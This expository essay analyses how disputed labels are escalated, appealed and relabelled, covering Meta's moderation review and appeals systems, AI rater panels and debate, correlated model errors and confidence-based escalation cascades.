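This objection is weak for a question such as whether a tutor's remark is a hint, because the experts mainly need a consistent definition for their research. It is much stronger for the pricing question, because telling raters to favour answers that serve the company's goal would end the dispute by choosing one side. OpenAI makes a similar point when it argues that greater intelligence isn't enough for a model to determine which ethical trade-offs to make. A developer who writes such a rule should record who made the choice and why, and keep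 the raters' original votes. As a small safeguard of this kind, the tutoring study instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to state the difference in the codebook if the two experts' reasons implied different rules, instead of silently choosing one.

### Which labels to redo

When a developer changes a rule, the existing labels still follow the old one. Relabelling only the contested examples won't correct all of them, because raters can agree by chance on an example that the instructions don't cover. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a certain kind of sarcastic comment harassment. Three raters chosen at random will all call it harassment 21.6% of the time and all call it harmless 6.4% of the time, so more than a quarter of these comments would never appear contested. If the developer's new rule classifies such comments as harassment, the 6.4% unanimously labelled harmless would keep the wrong label and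 contradict the corrected ones.

Relabelling everything takes a long time. In the tutoring study, labelling a disputed utterance and writing a reason took just under three minutes. At that pace, one expert would need about 190 hours to relabel all 4,032 test utterances, although undisputed ones would probably go faster. Having both experts independently relabel everything would double the time, not counting any discussion.

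A developer can save human effort by having language models label the whole dataset under the old rule and again under the new one, then asking people to review the examples whose labels changed. Because models can also miss what a rule implies, people should check a random sample of the rest. He and colleagues did not test this, but their method already requires models to label thousands of examples with several versions of a codebook.

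Test sets need the same attention as training data. When OpenAI measured how well successive models complied with the Model Spec, it scored older models against newer policies, and it says this accounts for a small part of the apparent improvement. Storing the version of the instructions with each label would let a developer distinguish improvements in the model from changes in the rules.

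## Extra reviewers, escalation and appeals in content moderation

Social media companies apply their written rules to far more posts than any panel could discuss. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Extra review can reach only a small share of these decisions, so what triggers it is important.

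Suppose someone posts "Nice to see you finally learned to read" under a stranger's comment on Facebook. An automated system scores the reply as likely harassment. It removes the reply or, if the score is less certain, sends it to a reviewer, who may be a person or, increasingly, a language model. Software can request more reviewers if the first votes leave too much doubt or if the reply is spreading fast. Specialists review the reply if its author is on a protected list or if another algorithm predicts that removal would be a mistake. Meta's systems trigger all of these steps. Once Meta has removed the reply, the author has to start any further review, first by appealing to Meta and then by taking the case to an outside body.

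An appeal can expose a mistake that all the reviewers made, because it doesn't depend on them disagreeing. But the person who appeals has an interest in the outcome, and many people with a good case never appeal.

### How CLARA decides when to stop asking

Facebook's researchers built a system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters) to decide how many reviewers a post needs. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a Bayesian model, and it is closely related to Dawid-Skene. CLARA estimates how common each label is, how often each reviewer confuses one label with another, and the probable true label of each post. It can also use scores from a machine-learning model by learning how they differ between violating and harmless posts. It makes its estimates by repeatedly drawing a plausible label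 for each post, given the current labels of the other posts. The share of draws that label a post as violating is the probability that it breaks the rules.

To illustrate the stopping rule with invented numbers, suppose 20% of the posts in a queue break the rules and every reviewer is right 90% of the time. The odds that a post breaks the rules start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A vote to remove multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, which gives 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If Facebook wants 95% confidence, it needs a second reviewer. Another vote to remove raises the probability to 95.3% and the review ends, while a vote to keep the post returns the probability to 20% and the post goes to a third reviewer. But if the first reviewer votes to keep the post, the probability of a violation drops to 2.7%, and one review is enough. A majority vote among three people would need at least two reviews for every post.

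In use at Facebook, CLARA saved up to 20% of all reviews compared with majority voting. But Nguyen and colleagues used simulated labels and mistakes to plot the trade-off between accuracy and the number of reviews. Facebook also used CLARA to estimate how much content breaks its rules. The full paper, *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), reports that this estimate stayed unbiased when reviewer quality changed.

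CLARA is efficient, but it is still a form of aggregation because it asks more people of the same kind the same question. This corrects slips but doesn't add missing context or clarify the rule. CLARA may also stop collecting reviews too early on difficult posts, where two reviewers can easily make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues observed that human errors often correlate with task difficulty, and planned to let the model account for this. A later model by the same team, described in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022), improved predictions of the true labels by 1–4% on public datasets.

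### From several reviewers to language models

A post's reach and potential harm can justify another review, as can doubt about its label. In its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta describes an internal system, Dynamic Multi Review, that sets the number of reviews a post needs by factors such as how fast it is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could do. Suppose 100 people will see one post, and the decision on it has a 30% chance of being wrong. A million people will see another, and the decision on that one has a 2% chance of being wrong. The expected number of people affected by a mistake is 30 for the first post and 20,000 for the second, so the extra reviewer should go to the second even though its label is much less doubtful.

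In January 2025 Meta announced that in more cases it would require several reviewers to reach a decision before it took a post down. It had also started to use language models for a second opinion on some content before enforcement. If the reviewer requirement means that two reviewers must both vote for removal, Meta will remove fewer harmless posts by mistake but also catch fewer violating ones. For example, if reviewers are independent and each is right 90% of the time, requiring both votes lowers the share of harmless posts removed from 10% to 1% and the share of violating posts caught from 90% to 81%. This trade-off fits Meta's decision to remove less content, and Meta presented the change as part of a plan to allow more speech.

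The value of the second opinion depends on how independent it is. Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A model trained this way will tend to repeat the reviewers' habitual mistakes, so its agreement with them adds little. The announcement also did not specify what happens when the model and the reviewers disagree. Google's advertising-safety pipeline uses stronger AI judges in that case.

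Since then Meta has gone from using models to check reviewers to using them to replace reviewers. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described plans to rely less on human review in areas that are easy to automate and to keep people for the most sensitive and difficult work. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported cuts to the contractors who had supplied many of its moderators. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers by June. The report also said that Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content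 by the end of the year, and gave an expected saving of billions of dollars a year.

In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that employees complained in November 2026 that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that some of the remaining teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. Both accounts can be right, because models that make fewer mistakes on average could still do worse than people on sarcasm or in smaller languages. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcome the likely benefits but name sarcasm, humour and coded language as continuing weaknesses. A second reader with more context would be most useful in these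 cases.

### Extra review for listed accounts

For years, Meta's best-known extra review, the cross-check programme, depended on who had written a post. When Meta's systems identified a violation by an ordinary user, the company usually removed the post immediately. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until further human reviewers had considered it. These reviewers could apply all of Meta's policies, including exceptions that depend on context. Ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could apply those exceptions.

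After the Wall Street Journal reported on its cross-check programme, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice. Clegg (2021), in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, defended cross-check as a second look at cases where a mistake was more likely or would do more harm, such as posts by journalists in conflict zones. This argument has some merit, since wrongly removing a prominent account's post deprives many people of it. But leaving up a violating post also does more harm when it reaches many people.

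In December 2022 the Oversight Board concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. Meta had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had a less clear path to inclusion. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, so a violating post could stay up during the period when it spread most. The programme also had a backlog because Meta selected more posts than its reviewers could handle.

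Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. This is the most serious finding for anyone thinking of copying the programme, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the additional reviewers corrected mistakes or just treated important customers more leniently. American laboratories that recheck every diagnosis of invasive cancer also choose cases by how harmful a mistake would be, but Elmore and colleagues were able to measure how few errors the rechecking corrected.

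The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, continued studying one and declined five. It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts, to use reviewers who know the language and region where possible, and to separate business entries from human rights entries where it could. It already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review finished. It refused to let users apply for protection or to mark protected accounts publicly, mainly because it feared that people would target the accounts or exploit the system. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts received while they awaited review, which would show how much exposure the delays allowed.

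Meta had by then added a second route into cross-check. From late 2021, an algorithm called the cross-check ranker identified posts at high risk of mistaken removal, regardless of who had written them. Meta said in its reply that the vast majority of cross-checked content came through this route, although only listed accounts received the extra review automatically. When the ranker's queue grew too long, Meta let the earlier decision stand after a certain time, even if no one had reviewed the post again.

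Meta consulted the Board again in March 2025 about extending the programme to more users. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta invested more in Dynamic Multi Review as a result, while its most specialised reviewers continued to review sensitive material such as journalism and activism. This is a better use of reviewers than a list of important people, because any user's post can qualify. Turner credits the change with reducing mistaken removals but gives no figures.

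### The right to complain in the European Union

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to give users at least six months to contest a moderation decision free of charge. Users can contest a removal, a suspended account or reduced visibility, and someone who reported a post can contest the decision to leave it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these appeals, and platforms may not leave them entirely to automated systems.

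Reports differ on who handles Meta's appeals. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* said that people would keep a large role in account appeals under the March 2026 plan, and the June report also said that human reviewers usually judge appeals. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. A model judging an appeal is likely to repeat the mistakes in the first decision if a similar model made it.

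Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, even if they haven't first complained to the platform. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's decision isn't binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. Its experts decide whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. Users pay nothing, and social media companies pay a fee for each case, according to RTÉ (2025). Since users choose which body hears their dispute, a body that depends on these fees has some incentive to rule in users' favor.

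The internal system handles vastly more cases. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, gives the European Commission's figures for the law's first two years. Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Between April 2025 and March 2026, by contrast, Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Its decisions took 65 days on average. In about 2,900 cases its experts were able to examine the content:

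| What the user disputed | Cases examined | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The system can work for an individual post. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. A three-month delay matters less for a portfolio or a training label than for a post about current events.

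Users submitted 193,137 cases to the Oversight Board in the last quarter of 2022, when the Board published five decisions, according to its *Q4 2022 transparency report*. The Board takes too few cases to serve as a general court of appeal, and its influence comes mainly from the changes to rules and procedures it recommends.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta measured the precision of its removals (the share that were correct) at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Yet platforms reverse about 30% of the decisions that Europeans contest, and the Appeals Centre disagrees with 52% of the removals it examines. These figures cover different platforms, places and kinds of decision, but they could differ this much even if they all described the same posts.

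Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, each by a different user, and 100 of the removals are wrong. Of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 50 appeal, as do 90 of the 900 whose posts broke the rules. A perfect appeals reviewer would reverse 50 of the 140 appealed removals, or 36%, although only 10% of all the removals were wrong. The other 50 wrong removals never reach the reviewer.

If *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, and *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong and correct removals that users appeal, the reversal rate is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). It equals *e* only if users appeal both kinds of removal equally often. With an error rate of 10%, the reversal rate would be 30% if wronged users were about four times as likely to appeal as other users. The reversal rate will be lower than the error rate if wronged users give up while determined rule-breakers contest everything.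 Frivolous appeals or coordinated reporting can distort it further.

Organisations can also change the rate by filing in bulk. Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech filed more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre's experts examined, all about posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre decided 68% of them against the platforms. Without these cases, the overall rate would fall from 59% to about 54%. Another organisation filed hundreds of disputes about racist comments after one football match, and the Centre ruled against Instagram in all 20 it had examined. Such campaigns are a good way to find gaps in enforcement, but many disputes about the same mistake can have a large effect on an average.

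Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default if a platform doesn't provide the disputed content within 30 days, so many reversals aren't findings of error. It did so in 7,378 cases, 72% of the total. Including these, users won 88% of all decisions, compared with 59% of the decisions in which someone looked at the content. In the extreme case, account suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, the Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes but got the content from Meta in fewer than 100. The 35% in the table therefore describes a small group of cases that depended on what platforms could or would hand over.

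A reversal can also be justified by new facts, which doesn't mean the first reviewer was careless. If the author explains that the reply about learning to read was a joke between friends, a reviewer may restore it even though removing it was reasonable based on the words alone.

A random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate of the error rate. Meta's precision figure is closer to this, but it depends on the people or models that decide what was correct, and it excludes violations that Meta left up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much the labels can affect such measurements. The measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise largely to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta is also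 starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If that AI resembles the models that remove posts, mistakes they share won't show up in the statistics, just as mistakes shared by the algorithm and the local grader didn't in the Thai eye-screening study.

### Do reversals reach the training data?

A reversed decision may be a valuable label because someone has reviewed a contested post again. Some evidence suggests that outside review changes Meta's procedures. The company expanded Dynamic Multi Review after consulting the Oversight Board, and the Board's guidance also led it to write more specific notices to users whose posts it removes after government reports. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and says it would implement or explore 80% of them, which can include ideas it later drops.

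There is much less evidence that individual reversals correct training labels. Facebook's human reviewers were already labeling training data, enforcing policies and reviewing appeals in 2020, so the company had the material to feed reversals back into training. Its newer models learn from past human decisions. Neither fact shows whether Meta replaces the original label when an appeal succeeds, and if it doesn't, the model learns the mistake that the appeal corrected. In 2026 the Board's co-chairs asked Meta to audit its models regularly on their actual performance and use the results for retraining, which suggests they did not think Meta had an established process for doing so.

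Platforms often don't act on decisions from outside bodies, even for the post in dispute. Of the more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' cases, Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. A platform seems unlikely to retrain a model on a ruling it has ignored, although it could in principle use the ruling as a training label without acting on the post.

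The Oversight Board had proposed that Meta measure how often extra review overturned the first decision for each kind of violation or language, and use those rates to adjust how quickly and severely it acted on posts awaiting review. Meta agreed to study the rates to find steps it could shorten, but refused to base new decisions on them because that would presume a violation before anyone had reviewed the post. This is a fair objection to treating all posts in one language as suspect, but it doesn't justify leaving a rule unclear when reviewers keep reversing decisions made under it, or continuing to train on labels that an appeal has overturned.

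A developer who trains on appeals has to correct for who appeals. In the example above, 36% of the appealed removals were wrong, compared with 10% of all removals. Counting each reversed case twice and each upheld case ten times would restore the original 100 wrong and 900 correct removals. But to choose those weights, the developer needs the appeal rates for wrong and correct removals, and can learn them only by checking a random sample of removals that nobody contested. Weighting can't correct for types of post whose authors never appeal, because there are no cases to weight.

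Whether and how to use a reversal as a label also depends on the reason for it. The Appeals Centre's 7,378 default decisions contain no judgement about the content, so they shouldn't become labels. If a joke is restored because it was between friends, the developer should store that context with the new label. A model trained only on the words "Nice to see you finally learned to read" and the label "harmless" would learn to permit the same remark between strangers.

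Successful appeals can help detect malfunctions even when they are poor labels. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of Meta's mistaken removals. People's willingness to appeal probably doesn't change much from day to day, so a sudden jump in successful appeals is good evidence that something has broken, whatever the true error rate is.

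## AI raters that debate and pass split cases to stronger judges

A company can use AI models to replace both its human reviewers and the panel that settles their disputes. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles built to find images that a safety classifier is likely to misjudge. One model reads the safety policy and proposes a borderline scene, and an image generator draws it. In one example, six puppies sit in separate transparent compartments in a shopping mall, like snacks in a vending machine, under the name "InstaPup". The bright setting looks harmless, but the policy covers animal exploitation.

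The classifier under test, called the target, and three model raters then label the image separately. If the raters agree with each other but not with the target, the system treats the target's label as a probable mistake and gives the image the raters' label. If the raters split, each reads the arguments for the competing labels and judges again. If they still disagree, three stronger models read the debate and decide by majority vote.

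All three raters agreed with the target on 347 of the 392 proposed images, unanimously disagreed with it on seven, and split on 38. After debate, they agreed on 27 of those 38. The other 11, or 2.8% of all the images, went to the stronger judges, who were unanimous on nine and split 2–1 on two. The stronger judges cast 33 votes, instead of the 1,176 needed to judge every image.

This approach is cheap, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of the resulting labels were right. They also didn't compare the debate labels with a majority vote of the raters' first answers, which would have cost nothing extra.

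### What the disputed images were worth

The researchers instead tested whether the disputed images were useful as examples. When the target judges a new image, the system finds the four most similar images in a pool and adds them to the prompt with their labels. One pool held 50 images that had caused either kind of disagreement, and an ordinary pool held 350 images chosen without regard to disagreement. The test set contained 872 unsafe and 46 safe images from a public benchmark, all of which an older Gemini model had misjudged without seeing the policy. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe images that the target passed as safe.

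| What the target received | False negative rate | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|---|
| No policy, no examples | 0.875 | 763 |
| Policy only | 0.413 | 360 |
| Policy and four examples from the 350 ordinary images | 0.297 | 259 |
| Policy and four examples from the 50 disputed images | 0.245 | 214 |

The written policy made the largest difference. The disputed images did better than an ordinary pool seven times as large. The 95% intervals for the two pools overlap slightly, but the difference could still be real. If the two results came from independent samples, the interval for the gap of five percentage points would run from about one to nine. A greater uncertainty is that the researchers built each pool only once, and another run might produce better or worse examples. When they built the pools with older Gemini models, the disputed images lowered the rate only to 0.405, hardly better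 than the policy alone. They also didn't test an ordinary pool of 50 images, which would have separated the effect of selection from that of pool size.

The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because it included only 46 safe images. The published precision implies that the target wrongly flagged about 17 of them with the policy alone and about 20 with the disputed examples added. It's therefore hard to tell whether the examples taught the target to recognise violations or just made it flag more images. On a private set of more than 3,000 real advertisements, the disputed examples lowered the false negative rate by only 2.8 percentage points compared with the policy alone, which Google had already refined many times.

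Liu and colleagues also tested whether people disagree more often on images that models disagree on. Two trained experts labelled 100 images selected for model disagreement and 100 ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. They disagreed with each other on 24 of the first group and 17 of the second. The interval for the difference runs from −4 to 18 points, so the true difference may be zero.

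The most important limitation is that the three raters were separate calls to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the main target in the tests. A misconception built into that model would probably appear in all three votes, so the affected image would be counted among the 347 agreements.

### Debate compared with a vote

Adding a debate round makes sense only if models judge better after reading each other's reasons. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a simple vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of the same small model. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.1% of questions correctly on average. The best form of debate reached 73.8%, and a majority vote on the first answers, without debate, reached 76.9%. The vote's whole lead came from arithmetic, as both methods scored about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With a small Llama model, voting stayed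 ahead even when arithmetic was excluded. On a set of human preferences between two chatbot answers, neither method did much better than guessing.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent keeps a weight for each answer and adds one to it whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then sees five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the new weights are 6 and 4, and the chance is still 60%. In a particular debate the agent may see five right answers and rise to 80%, or five wrong ones and fall to 30%, but its expected chance stays at 60%, a property that makes the process a martingale.

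The proof is correct, but it assumes that agents count answers and never weigh arguments, and weighing arguments is the main reason to hold a debate. The individual agents' measured accuracy was nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that this assumption was close to true for these models. In another test, the researchers stopped any agent that had found the right answer from abandoning it, and average accuracy rose to about 83%. That method requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result shows that debates often lost right answers that an agent had already found.

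Debate did much better on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three AI agents puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents debated one character at a time, using the characters' statements to work out each role. On puzzles with four characters, the share that teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69%. A stronger model broke ties in the final vote, but this can't explain the whole gain, because individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hearing other agents and how much from going through the puzzle again step by step.

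Like the crowd workers' word puzzles, these have answers that the others can check. Even so, an agent in a wrong majority corrected itself only 3.6% to 34% of the time, depending on the model, while an agent in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. If raters in a safety pipeline behave this way, debate will usually persuade the dissenter to join the majority and produce the same label as a vote. The label will then look unanimous even though the raters had split.

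Using different models can help, though not reliably. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* by Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), three models from different companies labelled financial, medical and legal texts and discussed only the ones they disagreed on. Discussion improved the group's majority label on most of the six datasets but made it worse on a set of medical notes. The best single model generally still did better than the group. Gemini 1.5 Pro often changed correct labels to match the other models' labels.

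How readily a model changes its verdict matters even more when there is no right answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit that had divided the site's commenters. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six debates and Gemini in 412. Most of the agreements they reached after an initial dispute were therefore GPT-4.1's original verdicts. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to verdicts it had already seen. The consensus depended on which model changed its verdict less readily and which answered first, so it would be a poor reason to discard the original split.

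Debate can also help a person decide. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on covid to judge factual claims about it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others, one copy acted as an adviser and argued for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

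This is good evidence that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. It doesn't show that debate is better than a vote, because Rahman and colleagues didn't test a vote. If three people were each right 63.2% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 69.3% of the time, almost the same as one person after an 11-minute debate. Real people share misconceptions about covid, so a vote would probably gain less, but it would be a much easier method to try first.

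### When models make the same mistake

Escalating only the cases where raters disagree misses any error that all the raters share, and AI raters share many. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

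The same pattern appears outside Colombian law. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more similar errors. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies, so using the best model from each of three companies doesn't guarantee three independent judgments.

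Researchers express this loss as an effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the judges count as about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority label of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered little of the lost accuracy.

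Kohli concludes that unanimous agreement among models is much weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

However, the same figures support escalation. The panel's majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge dissented on 251 of them. A perfect reviewer who saw every split would therefore have removed about 90% of the errors, but would have had to review 68% of the items. The Colombian results are similar. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so almost every question that the majority got wrong had a correct dissenter. Correlated errors hurt voting more than they hurt escalation, provided the panel is varied enough for a judge to dissent and the developer has the capacity to review the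 splits.

Panels made up only of the strongest models may not be varied enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two chatbot answers was better. On a general benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety comparisons, they were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

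Adding weaker models to a panel can make its mistakes more varied. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number of votes on the safety comparisons rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the majority's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the general benchmark, however, the mixed panel's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Weaker models may be worth including for escalation even when they don't improve the vote, because their dissent can flag an example for review.

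Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose three judges err independently on 5% of comparisons, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. When a reference label is wrong, the judges usually all give the right answer and are all marked wrong. This alone would make their errors appear correlated at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding up to 10% wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but accurate judges make few errors of their own, so bad labels would distort their correlation more. If so, part of the rise in correlation among better models comes from bad labels. A developer can check this by having people review a sample of the examples on which all the models contradict the reference.

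### Using human labels to set the threshold

A developer can also escalate examples when a single model's confidence is too low, using human labels to set the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this method with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. These models are now far behind the best, but the method works with any judge.

The judge first compares two answers several times. Each time, its prompt contains a few preferences from a different human annotator, so it imitates that person. Its confidence in an answer is the average probability these simulated annotators give it. If five of them give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, confidence in A is 0.7. For GPT-4, this method halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement, compared with asking the model how confident it was or using the probability it gave its answer.

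The researchers then choose a threshold using about 500 human-labelled comparisons. Suppose the developer wants the judge to match the human majority at least 85% of the time. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and gradually relaxes it. At each step, it counts how often the accepted judgements disagree with people and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, at 90% confidence. If 200 judgements pass and 20 disagree, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold can go lower. If 300 pass and 39 disagree, the observed rate is 13% but the upper limit is about 16%, so the procedure stops and uses the last threshold whose limit was below 15%.

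Each judge in the cascade has its own confidence threshold. A comparison goes to the cheapest model first and moves to the next one if confidence is too low. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no judgement. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, as the theory predicts. It judged 63% of the comparisons and used GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of those. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

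The savings depend on how many annotators the system simulates. With one, the cascade cost about a third less than having GPT-4 judge everything once. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much, and the share of comparisons it judged rose by only about two percentage points. The comparisons it left unjudged were also harder for people, who agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on those, compared with 90.2% on the ones it judged.

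The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the kind the system will judge later, which a developer should check. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the later answers came from different chatbots, but a new policy or a new type of user could break it. The guarantee also covers only the comparisons on which the system gives a verdict, and it concerns agreement with the human majority, which may be wrong.

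The agreement rate is also an average. If 90% of the accepted judgements are routine and match people 90% of the time, and the other 10% involve sarcasm and match only 40% of the time, overall agreement is 85%. A developer who cares about replies like "Nice to see you finally learned to read" would have to calibrate on sarcastic replies separately. Still, the method has an advantage over counting votes. If a judge is confidently wrong in the same way as every other model, its answers disagree with the human labels, and the threshold for accepting its judgements rises.

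People can also settle the disputed cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a content-moderation benchmark of 2,166 images with accompanying text. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judged every case twice, giving four votes per case. Experts reviewed every case with a 3–1 or 2–2 split, using the votes only to see where the difficulty lay. They could also label a case "underdetermined" if its outcome depended on missing context. For example, a graphic image may break the rules if someone posts it to shock people but be acceptable in medical education.

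Of the 1,161 cases the experts reviewed, they confirmed the provisional label in roughly 56%, changed at least part of it in 38%, and removed about 7% because no stable answer was possible. If the experts were right, a vote would have left many errors in the disputed cases. Splits were much more common here than in Google's pipeline, probably because the models came from two companies, each case needed several judgements, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases with missing context.

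Lu and colleagues also had experts audit 300 randomly chosen cases on which all four votes agreed. If an audit of that size finds no errors, a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among all the unanimous cases is below about 1%. With 30 cases, that upper limit would be about 10%.

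## Choosing who rates which comparison in preference data

A chatbot has to learn which of two acceptable answers is better, which labels such as "harassment" don't show. Suppose a user asks how to respond to the comment "Nice to see you finally learned to read." Answer A suggests a witty comeback, and answer B suggests ignoring the comment. Raters choose the answer they prefer, and thousands of such choices make up preference data. People can't judge every answer a chatbot writes during training, so the developer uses the preference data to train a reward model, which scores any answer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

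The developer has to decide which comparisons should get human labels, how many, and when a stronger AI judge would do as well. Researchers studying these choices often predict where a better rater would help, rather than waiting for raters to disagree.

### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has the score *r*ₐ and answer B has the score *r*ᵦ, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. The training penalty is the same one used for the harassment labels.

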